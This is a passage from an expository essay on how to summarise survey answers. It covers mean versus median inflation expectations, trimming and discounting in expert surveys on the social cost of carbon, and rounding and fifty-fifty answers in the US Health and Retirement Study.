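In their real data, most of the short-term variation in the mean follows the price of gasoline. This is good evidence that the movements are not random, because typing errors and jokes would not follow gasoline prices. It is weaker evidence that the mean measures expected inflation well, because people see gasoline prices constantly and may give them too much weight. Armantier and colleagues found that Michigan's wording, which refers to "prices in general", leads some people to think of particular prices they pay, and that these people are more likely to give extreme answers. This is why the New York Fed's question uses the word "inflation". To show that the median loses information, one would also have to check how closely the median follows gasoline prices.

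The New York Fed asks people how likely inflation is to fall within each of a fixed set of ranges. Gorodnichenko and Coibion object that the ranges are centred on zero, which may suggest to people that low inflation is normal, and that they become less suitable as inflation rises. Comerford argues that this method captures people's beliefs less accurately than a question they can answer in words. The New York Fed prefers it because the mean of a curve fitted to each person's probabilities is the same measure for everybody, while a point answer may not be. For a sizeable minority, though, the point answer lies in the tail of their own curve, so one of their two answers must be a poor guide to what they think, and the survey doesn't show which.

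The third choice is to keep people on the panel after their first survey. After correcting for all three, Gorodnichenko and Coibion get a New York Fed series that matches the other surveys, with expected inflation of about 5 to 6 percent. The match is impressive, but they made all three corrections at once, so we can't tell how much using the mean contributed to it. The New York Fed releases individual answers with a long delay, so in April 2025 Gorodnichenko and Coibion could not correct the figures for the months when the gap was widest. The dataset that accompanies *Household Disagreement About Expected Inflation* (2024) now covers both surveys up to November 2025, so anyone can compare the means and medians for most of 2025.

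An analyst can also report the tail separately, without switching to the mean. The New York Fed publishes an average of its respondents' probability distributions, which shows how much probability they put on high inflation. From the autumn of 2021, respondents put increasing probability on deflation three years ahead, a change that a mean could hide because a growing low tail can cancel out a growing high one.

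### How much weight a tail can carry

Some measures depend on the tail even more than the mean does. The Cleveland Fed's *How Anchored Are Short-Run Inflation Expectations Today?* concludes that in 2025 households' one-year expectations were further from being "anchored" than in the late 1970s. Expectations are well anchored when they stay close to the central bank's target. The measure is the average squared distance between each person's forecast xᵢ and the target, and it splits into two parts:

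average of (xᵢ − target)² = (mean − target)² + average of (xᵢ − mean)²

The first part is how far the average forecast is from the target, and the second is how much people disagree. In the example with forecasts of 3 and 15 percent and a target of 2, each person at 3 contributes 1 to the average and each person at 15 contributes 169. When the high group doubles from 10 to 20 percent of the sample, the measure rises from 17.8 to 34.6, and disagreement makes up two-thirds of the final value. Disagreement also accounts for most of the movement in the real data.

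The Cleveland Fed's analysts first drop the highest and lowest 5 percent of answers. This protects the measure from a few absurd numbers, but it can exaggerate the growth of a large tail. In the example, trimming removes half of the high group when that group is 10 percent of the sample, but only a quarter when it is 20 percent. The trimmed measure therefore nearly triples, from 10.3 to 29.0, although the high group only doubles.

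### Confusion, first interviews and partisanship

Critics of the high figures doubt that people who answer 15 percent really expect it. The Advisor Perspectives article points out that the share expecting 15 percent or more over the long run was higher in 2025 than in 1980, when actual inflation was in double digits. Households had heard about tariffs of 25, 30 or 145 percent, which are hard to turn into a forecast for overall prices. A tariff also tends to raise prices once, whereas the long-run question is about average inflation over 5 to 10 years.

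Round numbers are another sign of uncertainty. If hardly anyone answers 9 or 11 percent in a given month, the Mercatus Center's *Consumer Inflation Uncertainty Is Rising* treats people who answer 10 percent that month as probably very uncertain. They may mean "a lot, but I don't know how much", yet the mean counts their answer as exactly 10.

People also tend to lower their forecasts after taking part in a survey. Gorodnichenko and Coibion cite research by Kim and Binder finding that people's first forecasts are usually about two percentage points higher than their third. Armantier and colleagues report that the median respondent's forecast changes by nearly 1.4 points between the first and second surveys, then by a smaller, fairly stable amount each month. Their figure measures only the size of the change, so it doesn't show whether people revise their forecasts downwards.

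Critics of the high figures take this finding as a sign that many first answers are guesses that people abandon once they have looked up the inflation rate. Gorodnichenko and Coibion reply that the panel is then no longer representative, because most of the public has not been prompted by a survey to follow the news, so they would use only first answers. That would change the results a great deal, since only about one New York Fed respondent in eight is new each month. If the other seven all answered two percentage points lower than they first did, the panel's mean would be 1.75 points below the newcomers' mean.

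The New York Fed argues that the mix of new and experienced respondents stays constant, so learning lowers the median by the same amount every month and changes in the median reflect real changes in expectations. This holds only if the effect of learning is also constant. According to Advisor Perspectives, research suggests that the effect is largest when inflation is most uncertain. In that case, experienced respondents lower the published median most at times like early 2025, and the survey could understate a real rise. Michigan also interviews some people more than once, so its results don't consist only of first impressions either.

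Partisanship, as well as confusion, can affect inflation forecasts. Farhart and Struby (2025), in *Knowledgeable Partisans and Inflation Expectations*, surveyed Americans around the 2024 election, under a Democratic president. Republicans' average inflation forecast was nearly three percentage points higher than Democrats', and the gap was widest among the people who knew most about politics, which suggests that ignorance was not the cause. Republicans also reported higher inflation over the previous year, by 3.5 points. An earlier paper, *Inflation Expectations and Political Polarization* (Struby and Farhart, 2024), attributes a sizeable part of the gap in forecasts to strategic answering, meaning that people choose an answer to make a political point.

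After a Republican became president in 2025, the pattern reversed. The Cleveland Fed found that one-year forecasts rose sharply among Democrats and independents, while Republicans' only recovered from a dip in late 2024. Fortune (2026) reports that independents and Republicans drove the 2026 rise in long-run expectations, and that Republicans' expectations were more than double their level of February 2025. Partisanship explains this rise less well, because Republicans who wanted to make a Republican president look good would have reported lower expectations.

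The median gives only partial protection against partisan answers. If a third of respondents belonged to one party and all of them gave very high numbers, the national median would be the 75th percentile of everyone else's answers. The University of Michigan (2026) defends its national estimates by noting that they match those for independents. This suggests that partisans who exaggerate in opposite directions don't distort the estimates much, but it doesn't show whether the independents' own high answers are sincere.

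### Checking the forecasts

The one-year forecasts from April 2025 can be compared with actual inflation over the year to April 2026. The New York Fed's median of 3.6 percent was closer than Michigan's 6.5 percent if inflation was below about 5 percent. Michigan's long-run forecasts from that month cover a period that ends between 2030 and 2035, so they cannot be checked until then.

Even a perfect score for forecast accuracy would not show which summary better describes what households believe. D'Acunto, Malmendier and Weber (2022), in *What Do the Data Tell Us About Inflation Expectations?*, find that households' forecasts are too high on average and widely spread. With such forecasts, a summary that discounts high answers will usually look more accurate, even if it misrepresents what people believe, because a faithful report of mistaken beliefs is a poor forecast.

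Household surveys have a mixed record of predicting inflation. Bruine de Bruin, van der Klaauw and colleagues (2010) note in *Expectations of Inflation* that the median household forecast is sometimes more accurate than professional forecasters and statistical models, but the Chicago Fed reports that forecasters very often find household surveys less predictive than surveys of firms and professionals. A central bank that only wanted to predict inflation could use whichever summary had the best record.

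The Federal Reserve also wants to know whether expectations will affect pay and spending, which is best tested by what people do. If each household's response were proportional to its forecast, the total response would depend on the mean, so the tail would matter a great deal. Armantier and colleagues cite research showing that consumers act on their stated expectations in sensible ways. In 2025, however, the share of people who thought it was a good time to buy large household goods rose only modestly and stayed far below its peak around 1980, according to Advisor Perspectives. Perhaps the people who answered 15 percent did not act on it, or could not afford to buy early. Researchers could find out by tracking those people's purchases and pay demands, which national averages don't show.

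## Economists' answers on climate damage and discount rates

The best summary of household inflation forecasts depends on what the central bank wants to know. Climate economists usually put survey answers into a calculation, often of the social cost of carbon, which is the harm done by emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide, expressed in today's dollars. Governments can use it to set a carbon tax. Depending on the calculation, an extreme answer can change the result enormously or hardly at all.

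### From probabilities of loss to a cost per ton

Economists usually estimate the social cost of carbon by adding a ton of emissions to a computer model of the economy and the climate. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited*, Pindyck (2018) objected that economists can learn little about catastrophes from such models, and he surveyed experts instead. In March and April 2016 he wrote to 6,833 people who had published highly cited work on climate change. About 1,000 replied, and roughly 600 gave usable answers.

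The respondents estimated the probability that, without new climate policies, climate change would reduce world GDP in 50 years by at least 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. They also gave the most likely losses in 2066 and 2150, and a discount rate (the yearly rate at which future money loses value compared with money today). For emissions, they gave the growth rate they expected and the growth rate that would practically rule out a loss of 20 percent or more.

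Pindyck fitted three kinds of curve to the probabilities: a gamma curve, a lognormal curve and a Fréchet curve, which has the heaviest tail. From each curve he calculated the expected loss of GDP in 50 years, first with all outcomes included and then with losses of 20 percent or more ruled out. The difference, L, is the benefit of preventing a catastrophe. For the full group, the gamma curve gives expected losses of 13.9 and 6.9 percent, so L is 7 percent of GDP. The cost per ton is the present value of all the GDP saved, divided by the tons of emissions avoided, which Pindyck also discounts:

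GDP saved = Y × L × β / [(1 − e^(−50β)) × (r − g) × (r + β − g)]

tons avoided = Q × (h₀ − h₁) / [(r − h₀) × (r − h₁)]

Here Y and Q are current yearly GDP and emissions, g is the growth rate of GDP without climate change (2 percent), and r is the discount rate. Emissions would grow at h₀ without new policies and must grow at h₁ or less to prevent a catastrophe. β describes how quickly the damage builds up. With the full group's average answers, the GDP saved is worth about 14 years of current GDP, and the tons avoided equal about 148 years of current emissions. Pindyck's worked example uses $75 trillion of GDP and 33 billion tons of emissions a year, which gives a cost of about $209 a ton, compared with the roughly $40 the US government was then using.

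### Trimming outliers and keeping confident respondents

Pindyck's main result, $200 or more, comes from a slightly trimmed sample. He dropped people whose most likely loss for 2150, or whose probability of losing at least 5 percent by 2066, was outside the 5th to 95th percentiles. He reports that the results without this step are "qualitatively the same". He then tried a narrower range, the 10th to 90th percentiles, and separately kept only people who rated their confidence in their probabilities at 3 or more out of 5.

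| Respondents | Number | Cost per ton: gamma, lognormal, Fréchet | Average discount rate | Average emissions growth expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, 5th to 95th percentiles | 534 | $209, $278, $295 | 2.93% | 2.34% |
| All, 10th to 90th percentiles | 409 | $147, $217, $243 | 2.91% | 2.38% |
| Confident, 5th to 95th percentiles | 230 | $108, $135, $138 | 2.61% | 2.46% |
| Confident, 10th to 90th percentiles | 212 | $67, $84, $86 | 2.58% | 2.48% |

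Narrowing the range lowers the cost by 18 to 30 percent, keeping only confident respondents lowers it by about half, and doing both lowers it by about 70 percent. Pindyck's abstract gives the combined result as $80 to $100, slightly higher than the figures in the last row.

Pindyck's formula and published averages suggest that the confident group's cost is lower mainly because they have a smaller gap between the discount rate and the growth rate of emissions, r − h₀. This gap is 0.59 percentage points for everyone, 0.15 for confident respondents, and 0.10 for confident respondents in the narrower range. Pindyck instead attributes the lower cost mainly to the group's lower probabilities of extreme losses, but working backwards from the costs gives a similar L for confident respondents (about 8 to 10 percent of GDP, depending on the curve) and for everyone (7 to 10 percent).

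The formula for tons avoided divides by this gap, so the tons rise from 148 years' worth of current emissions to roughly 650 and then 1,000, while the GDP saved only about doubles. If the other inputs were set to the full group's averages, the confident respondents' answers about damage would give a cost about as high as the full group's, though this is approximate because the published averages are rounded. The drop from $200 to $80 is therefore weak evidence that confident experts expect smaller catastrophes.

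Pindyck also calculated a separate cost for each of 386 respondents and averaged the costs. He gave everyone the same discount rate, 3 percent, and the same expected emissions growth, 2.3 percent, so differences in these inputs could not narrow the gap. With the best-fitting curve for each person, the mean was $291. About a third of the individual costs were below $100, and a few were above $1,000. The mean was $174 for economists and $316 for climate scientists. Pindyck did not report this calculation for confident respondents, although it would be a better test of his explanation.

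### Trimming when rare losses drive the result

In the full group, narrowing the range does take effect through the answers about damage, lowering L to between 5 and 9 percent of GDP. Whether that is an improvement depends on why the people Pindyck removed gave high answers.

In a numerical example in Pindyck's appendix, a hypothetical expert gives a 5 percent chance of losing 20 percent of GDP and a 4 percent chance of losing half of it, with smaller losses or none otherwise. Preventing all climate damage is then worth $124 per ton. If the two worst outcomes are impossible and the other probabilities rise in proportion, it is worth $55. Disagreement about the 9 percent chance of catastrophe can therefore more than double the estimated cost, even if experts agree on everything else.

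Trimming removes such disagreements even when they are sincere. Suppose 19 experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 percent and one puts it at 50 percent. The mean is 3.45 percent, and dropping one answer from each end reduces it to 1 percent. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, the expected loss falls from $3.45 trillion to $1 trillion. An analyst might reasonably trust the twentieth expert less, but giving that answer a quarter of the usual weight still produces a mean of 1.6 percent, so dropping it is right only if it deserves almost no weight.

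There are good reasons to distrust some high answers. Pindyck notes that a probability can't be below zero, so errors in estimating a small one tend to be upwards. Only about 9 percent of the people he contacted gave usable answers, and those with strong views may have been more likely to reply, or may have exaggerated on purpose. Trimming could reduce this bias, but it would also remove well-informed pessimists. Pindyck suggests interviewing experts to uncover misunderstandings, which would be a better reason to exclude an answer than its size. It is also more sensible to weight answers by confidence than by size, though confident people can be wrong too.

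*Rethinking the Social Cost of Carbon Dioxide*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes how a US federal working group produced its estimates by running three models 10,000 times each, discarding the extreme values and averaging the rest. An extreme value may result from a fault in the model, but if it represents a possible future, discarding it removes part of the risk that the average is supposed to measure.

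Pindyck treated answers of 0 and 100 percent as overconfident. He replaced a 0 percent chance of losing at least 2 percent of GDP with 1 percent, and a 0 percent chance of losing at least half of GDP with one in a million. He replaced 100 percent with values between 95 and 99 percent, and dropped anyone who had answered only 0s and 100s. The exact replacements for 0 should matter little, because he fitted the curves to probabilities, not log odds.

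### Why Weitzman averaged discount factors

For *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) asked 2,160 economists what discount rate to apply to projects to counter climate change. *The Rate of Discount for Public Investments*, a chapter of a public finance textbook, gives a mean of just under 4 percent and a standard deviation of just under 3. *Positively gamma discounting* (Freeman and Groom, 2014) gives the range of answers as −3 to 27 percent.

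At a discount rate of x, a dollar due in t years is worth e^(−xt) dollars today, a number called the discount factor. A government needs the present value of a project's benefits to decide whether the project is worth its cost, and that value depends on the discount factor. Weitzman therefore averaged the economists' discount factors instead of their rates.

Newell and Pizer (2003) give an example in which a project pays $1,000 in 200 years and the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1 or 7 percent. At the average rate, 4 percent, the payment is worth 34 cents today. But it is worth $135 at 1 percent and almost nothing at 7 percent, so its expected value today is about $68, about 200 times as much as the 34 cents.

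### Deriving the effective rate

The economists' answers roughly followed a gamma distribution, the family of curves that the AI survey researchers fitted to waiting times. Its density is

f(x) = bᵃ x^(a−1) e^(−bx) / Γ(a)

Its mean is m = a/b and its variance is s² = a/b², which gives a = m²/s² and b = m/s². The average discount factor for year t is then

A(t) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−xt) f(x) dx = (b/(b + t))ᵃ

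The integral is easy because multiplying f(x) by e^(−xt) only changes the b in the exponent to b + t. The effective discount rate in year t is the proportional rate at which A(t) is falling:

−A′(t)/A(t) = a/(b + t) = (m²/s²)/(m/s² + t) = m/(1 + ts²/m)

With a mean m of 4 percent, a standard deviation s of 3 percent and t = 100, the term ts²/m is 100 × 0.0009/0.04 = 2.25. The effective rate is 4/(1 + 2.25), or about 1.2 percent.

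This is the rate at which value falls from one year to the next around year 100. The average rate over the century is 2.1 percent, which makes a dollar due in 100 years worth 12 cents today. At a constant 4 percent it would be worth 1.8 cents. The textbook also gives Weitzman's approximate schedule: 4 percent for the first five years, 3 percent until year 25, 2 percent until year 75, 1 percent until year 300, and 0 after that. The combined rate declines even though Weitzman asked each economist for a single constant rate.

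### The lowest answers dominate distant years

The effective rate falls because higher rates produce smaller discount factors, which contribute less to the average. For example, five economists might answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 percent, which also average 4 percent.

| Discount rate | $1,000 in 100 years, worth today | Share of the total | $1,000 in 300 years, worth today | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
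| 1% | $367.88 | 66% | $49.79 | 95% |
| 2% | $135.34 | 24% | $2.48 | 5% |
| 3% | $49.79 | 9% | $0.12 | under 1% |
| 5% | $6.74 | 1% | under $0.01 | under 1% |
| 9% | $0.12 | under 1% | under $0.01 | under 1% |
| Average | $111.97 | | $10.48 | |

If the fifth economist answers 27 percent instead of 9, the mean rate nearly doubles, from 4 to 7.6 percent, but the average value of the payment in 100 years falls by only two cents. If the first economist answers 0 instead of 1 percent, the average value more than doubles, to $238. An analyst looking only at the rates would worry about the 27, although the 0 changes the average value far more.

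The gamma curve with a mean of 4 percent and a standard deviation of 3 percent shows the same pattern. About 11 percent of its answers are below 1 percent, and they account for half of the average discount factor at 100 years and 89 percent at 300 years.

Negative answers would affect the average even more. The textbook reports that only three of Weitzman's respondents gave one. His gamma curve covers only rates above zero, so it gives no probability to a rate of zero or less. If he had averaged the raw discount factors instead, the single answer of −3 percent would have made a dollar due in 300 years worth at least $3.75 today, compared with 2.6 cents under the gamma curve. Choosing that curve therefore limited the influence of extreme answers, as an outlier rule would. A government might well refuse to let one economist in 2,160 make the distant future more valuable than the present, but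 that is a judgement about which answers to accept, and fitting a curve makes the judgement easy to overlook.

Freeman and Groom refitted the gamma curve using only answers above zero and a different statistical method, and got a standard deviation of about 2.5 percent. This raises the effective rate in year 100 from 1.2 to about 1.6 percent.

### Averaging after the transformation

In general, an analyst who needs an expected value should first convert each answer into the quantity the decision depends on, then average the results. The order matters whenever the conversion is nonlinear. Pindyck averages the costs themselves for his individual estimates, but he averages the inputs first for his group estimates, which is how two nearly equal averages could lower the cost per ton.

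In the example with five economists, as with the two earthquake scales, the median is the same whether it is taken before or after the conversion, here from discount rates to present values. The median present value of the amount due in 100 years is $49.79, the same as the present value at the median rate of 3 percent. But the median is the middle economist's valuation, so it can't replace an expected value.

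Dong, Tol and Wang (2025), in *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, tested the effect of the order on survey data from 79,273 people in 76 countries. They estimated how strongly each person discounts the future and calculated the social cost of carbon for each. The average of these costs was $30.50 per ton of carbon, while the cost for a person with average preferences was only $5.40. The median was $7. (A ton of carbon makes about 3.7 tons of carbon dioxide, so these figures are not directly comparable with Pindyck's.)

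People who hardly discount the future explain most of the gap between the average cost and the cost for average preferences, and their number is uncertain. The survey measured patience and attitudes to risk on general scales, which Dong and colleagues converted to two discounting parameters by matching them to a survey of about 200 economists. They did not allow either parameter to be negative. With other conversions, the average cost was 4 to 14 times the cost for average preferences. Across all their alternative assumptions, the ratio ranged from 2.7 to 195.

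The rule also requires the analyst to identify the right quantity, which economists have found difficult for discounting. One can ask what $1,000 in 200 years is worth today, or how much to invest today to have $1,000 on average by then. The first method gives $68. For the second, a dollar grows to about $7 at 1 percent and about $1.2 million at 7 percent, an average of roughly $600,000, so investing less than a fifth of a cent would be enough. The answers differ because the lowest rate dominates an average of present values, while the highest dominates an average of future values.

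Gollier and Weitzman (2010), in *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, conclude that the long-run rate does fall towards its lowest possible value once people plan their spending optimally. But Szekeres, in *Correcting the Error in Gamma Discounting*, argues that Weitzman defined expected present value incorrectly, and Gollier (2016), in *Gamma discounters are short-termist*, finds that no standard social preference supports Weitzman's method in general. Gollier also finds that Weitzman's rates are too high if economic growth in one period is correlated with growth in the next, so the lack of general support for the method need not mean that its rates are too low.

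### Disagreement between experts and one person's uncertainty

Weitzman's calculation treats the 2,160 answers as if they were the beliefs of one uncertain person who thinks each is equally likely to be right. Freeman and Groom object that this may be a misreading. The survey asked what "real interest rate" the economists thought should be used, so an answer could be a forecast of future interest rates or an ethical view about what we owe to later generations.

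If the answers are forecasts, their spread exaggerates the uncertainty about the average, as it did with the guesses of the ox's weight. For n independent, unbiased forecasts, Freeman and Groom show that the average discount rate over H years is approximately

m − s²H/(2n)

With m = 4 percent, s = 3 percent and n = 2,160, the rate for 100 years is 3.998 percent, so it barely declines.

Economists learn from the same theories and data, so their forecasts are not independent. How closely their errors are related can't be determined from Weitzman's survey, so Freeman and Groom tried several possibilities. Even if the 2,160 answers contained only as much information as 12 independent ones, the discount rate over 400 years would be 72 percent of the short-term rate, compared with 32 percent under Weitzman's method. The social cost of carbon would be about a third of what his method gives. But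 if economists share a bias, their average could be further from the truth than even the full spread of answers suggests.

If the answers are ethical views, surveying more economists measures the disagreement more precisely but does not reduce it. Averaging discount factors then gives the most patient respondents nearly all the influence over distant years. Freeman and Groom note that some economic theories justify this, but that majority voting would produce the median rate, which does not decline. Some answers may also combine an ethical view with a forecast of economic growth, and then only the forecast becomes more certain as more people answer. Asking respondents what their rates represented would have helped to separate the two.

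## Round-number answers in the US Health and Retirement Study

The economists Weitzman surveyed gave one number each, so nobody could tell what an answer of 4 percent represented. Researchers have a better chance with the US Health and Retirement Study (HRS), whose staff ask the same people for dozens of probabilities. They have interviewed older Americans every two years since 1992. One question asks for the percent chance, from 0 to 100, that the respondent will live to be 75 or more. Others concern losing a job, leaving an inheritance or the future of the stock market.

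*Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) covers the answers from the seven rounds between 2002 and 2014. Each round had 22 to 38 of these questions, and the average respondent answered about 107 across all seven. The table shows the share of respondents who gave each kind of answer to three of the questions.

| Answer (percent of people asked) | Living to 75 or more | Mutual funds rising by next year | Medical bills of $8,000 or more next year |
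|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 | 20.4 | 9.3 | 26.0 |
| 50 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 7.9 |
| Another multiple of 10 | 39.0 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
| 25 or 75 | 8.2 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| Another multiple of 5 | 5.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Any other number | 1.4 | 0.9 | 7.1 |
| No answer | 3.8 | 15.7 | 0.9 |

Respondents could have given answers such as 37 or 62, but hardly anyone did. Most of the few unrounded answers were near the ends of the scale, which is why they are more common for questions about large medical bills, which most people are unlikely to face.

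Although the heap at 50 is harder to interpret, some of the heaping at 0 and 100 is probably sincere. When asked for the chance that they would leave any inheritance, 76 percent of people answered 0 or 100, and someone who owns a house outright has good reason to be almost certain of leaving one.

### What a 50 can mean

Someone who gives a 50 percent chance of reaching 75 may have thought about it and settled on even odds, or may mean "I don't know". In ordinary English, "it's fifty-fifty" can express either.

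The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin noticed that many people answered 50 in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, although few could have had a reason to. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) reports two studies in which this surplus of 50s appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves and vanished when they were shown an explicit response scale. The change of format should not have mattered if people had really believed the odds were even.

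In *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000) studied what affects the surplus of 50s, using a large sample of adolescents and adults. People said 50 less often when the question was about a percentage of a population than when it was about one person's risk. Children, less educated adults and people less comfortable with numbers said 50 more often, as did people judging events they felt little control over.

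A more direct test is to ask people what they meant. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, had 1,020 people judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years and then say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. People who had answered 50 were more likely than others to say they did not know. Answers from people who said they did not know were also less closely related to their age, illnesses and visits to specialists, so they contained less information about their actual risk.

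The HRS has also included a follow-up question for people who answer 50. *Apparent age and gender differences in survival optimism* (Comerford, 2021) cites work by Hurd in which most people who gave themselves a 50 percent chance of reaching 75 did not choose even odds when the follow-up offered that option. People contradicted their answers of 50 even more often when the question was about the stock market.

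Including numbers in the question seems to reduce the surplus of 50s. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed 1,202 people an intelligence forecast and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. The surplus was larger among those who read only "likely" or "unlikely" than among those who read a numerical range, with or without the words.

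How much damage the false 50s do depends on the event. If a share u of respondents answer 50 because they don't know, and the others average p percent, the mean of all the answers is

p + u × (50 − p)

If one person in ten answers 50 percent, an average of 65 percent among the others becomes 63.5 overall, which hardly matters, but an average of 2 percent for a rare event becomes 6.8, more than three times as high.

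Deleting every 50 would remove the sincere ones too. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, proposed redistributing only the excess. As Comerford describes it, they moved the excess 50s to values that people had used less often than expected under a smooth distribution. This can correct the distribution for the group, but it can't identify whose 50 was insincere, so it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know how a particular person's beliefs affect their savings.

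### Inferring each person's rounding habit

An answer of 50 is more informative if we know the same person also answered 45 and 62 to other questions. Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari built a method on this idea in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010), using the 2006 HRS interviews.

The analyst first finds the finest scale a person used across all their answers in an interview. Somebody whose answers are all multiples of 10, with at least one that isn't 0, 50 or 100, counts as rounding to the nearest 10. A single answer of 35 would put them among those who round to the nearest 5. The analyst then replaces each answer with an interval containing every belief that would round to it. The table shows the resulting intervals for an answer of 100. The shares are from the 2014 interviews, and the missing 1 percent of people answered none of the questions.

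| Finest answers the person gave | Share of respondents | Belief behind an answer of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0 and 100 | 2.6% | 50 to 100 |
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 2.2% | 75 to 100 |
| Other multiples of 10 | 32.9% | 95 to 100 |
| Other multiples of 5 | 42.7% | 97.5 to 100 |
| Numbers that are not multiples of 5 | 18.4% | 99.5 to 100 |

A person who answered 0, 20, 50, 70 and 100 to five questions rounds to the nearest 10, so the 20 becomes the range 15 to 25, the 50 becomes 45 to 55 and the 70 becomes 65 to 75. The 0 becomes 0 to 5 and the 100 becomes 95 to 100, because a probability can't be below 0 or above 100.

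The last step is to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the group's mean or median. Suppose the 70 was this person's stated chance of living to 75, and four other people answered the same question.

| Finest scale the person uses | Answer | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only 0, 50 and 100 | 50 | 25 to 75 |
| Multiples of 10 | 70 | 65 to 75 |
| Multiples of 10 | 30 | 25 to 35 |
| Multiples of 5 | 65 | 62.5 to 67.5 |
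| Any whole number | 98 | 97.5 to 98.5 |

Taken at face value, the answers have a mean of 62.6 percent and a median of 65. The mean would be 55 if every belief were at the bottom of its interval and 70.2 if every belief were at the top. The median would be 62.5 and 75 in those two cases, and these are its bounds because raising anyone's belief can never lower the median. The answer of 50 accounts for about two-thirds of the uncertainty in the mean.

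Surveying more people does not narrow these bounds. If everyone rounds to the nearest 10, the mean of a million answers could still be wrong by 5 points, but only if everyone rounded in the same direction. That is unlikely in the middle of the scale, where roundings up and down mostly cancel, but much more plausible at the ends. Suppose 100 people round to the nearest 10, and 90 of them give an event a chance of 0 while the others say 10. The mean is 1 percent, but the bounds are 0.5 and 6 percent. If any of the 90 answers of 0 are wrong, they are too low, because a chance can't be below 0.

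Treating rounded answers as exact can also mislead researchers about behaviour. Giustinelli and colleagues imagine two people who round to the nearest 25 percent. One believes the chance of living past 75 is 37 percent and reports 25, while the other believes it is 38 percent and reports 50. If the second works slightly longer hours, a researcher will conclude that a 25-point difference in expectations has almost no effect. If their beliefs were instead 40 and 60 percent, both would report 50, and any difference in their hours would seem unrelated to expectations.

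The data can rule out less when answers are treated as intervals. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (2020), on tests of whether people's beliefs fit what later happens, notes that the tests become less stringent when an answer of 5 percent can stand for anything from 2.5 to 7.5 percent.

### Are rounding habits stable?

The method depends on people rounding fairly consistently. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted people into seven categories, from those who answered nothing to those who used unrounded numbers in the middle of the scale. Between 2002 and 2014, 39 percent stayed in the same category and another 39 percent moved to a neighbouring one, a stability the researchers call remarkable.

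Much of the agreement between people's 2002 and 2014 categories would be expected by chance, because most people were in just two neighbouring categories, multiples of 10 and multiples of 5. Given the overall shares in each year, about 29 percent would have been in the same category both times, and 69 percent in the same or a neighbouring one, even if their 2014 habits had been unrelated to their 2002 habits. People's rounding habits do persist, but only loosely. A single answer of 35 can also change someone's category, so one interview is an unreliable basis for classifying them.

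The categories also don't explain why people round. Some people may have only a vague idea of the probability, while others have a definite belief and round it to keep the conversation simple. *Psychological AI* notes that people asked for the time tend to round to the nearest 5 or 15 minutes even when a digital watch shows them the exact time, so a round number doesn't prove ignorance. Rounding also varies with the setting. In *Video in Survey Interviews*, a study of numerical questions in general, people talking to a live interviewer by video were more likely to round at least one answer than people filling in a web form.

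### Finer answers near the ends of the scale

Using answers from up to seven interviews per person, Giustinelli and colleagues found that many people round more coarsely in the centre of the scale, from 25 to 75, than in the tails. They could not have seen this pattern from one interview per person. Depending on the topic, 40 to 61 percent gave finer answers in the tails and 3 to 7 percent gave finer answers in the centre. The pattern was strongest for personal finances.

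This use of the scale is sensible because a five-point difference changes the odds far more near the ends than in the middle.

They therefore gave each person two rounding habits, one for the tails and one for the centre, and worked them out separately for health, personal finances and the general economy. Suppose someone's answers about personal finances are 5, 30, 60 and 85. Under the 2010 method, the 5 and the 85 show that this person rounds to the nearest 5, so the 30 becomes 27.5 to 32.5. Under the newer method, the person rounds to the nearest 5 in the tails but to the nearest 10 in the centre, so the 5 still becomes 2.5 to 7.5, but the 30 becomes 25 to 35.

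The newer method also requires more evidence before it classes someone as precise. It needs two finely rounded answers instead of one, though the second can come from a question on another subject. Giustinelli and colleagues chose this rule because they considered it worse to use an interval so narrow that it may not contain the person's real belief than one so wide that it makes the results vaguer. They also put people who use only 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 in a separate category. Under the old rules, a single answer of 75 counted as evidence of rounding to the nearest 5.

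People with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests rounded less, and people over 80 rounded more than those in their fifties. An analyst who compares the means of these groups is therefore comparing answers that differ in precision.

### Why noisy answers move the mean inwards

Besides rounding, people misread the question, guess, or give a different number from the one they would have given the day before. Such errors could cancel out on a scale without limits, but on a scale from 0 to 100, errors near 0 can be large only if they are upward, as Pindyck noted about climate catastrophes.

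Suppose each person's answer is equally likely to be 10 points above or below their real belief, except that answers can't go past the ends of the scale.

| Real belief | Possible answers | Mean answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 or 12 | 6% |
| 50% | 40 or 60 | 50% |
| 98% | 88 or 100 | 94% |

The mean triples for the unlikely event, although the errors were symmetrical before the scale cut them off at 0. People who answer 50 because they don't know also raise the mean. Some coarse rounding lowers it, since a person who uses only 0, 50 and 100 reports a belief of 10 percent as 0.

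In English data, answers are pulled strongly toward the middle of the scale. Comerford compared what 8,694 people over 50 said about their chances of living another 11 to 15 years with official life tables for their age and sex. On the fitted line, people with a 20 percent chance of surviving gave an average answer of about 39 percent, and people with an 80 percent chance gave about 67 percent. Each extra point of real probability raised the average answer by only 0.47 points. If this were entirely due to people answering 50 because they didn't know, more than half of all respondents would have had to do so. That is hard to believe, since only 22 percent of Americans answered 50 to the similar HRS question. Other errors, or mistaken beliefs, must account for much of the pull.

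This compression can make groups appear to differ when they don't. Earlier researchers had concluded that women are more pessimistic than men about their survival. But women are more likely than men to reach 80, and people underestimate the chance of likelier events by more. When Comerford compared women and men whose real chance was 79.5 percent, both groups answered around 65 percent on average, with no reliable difference between them.

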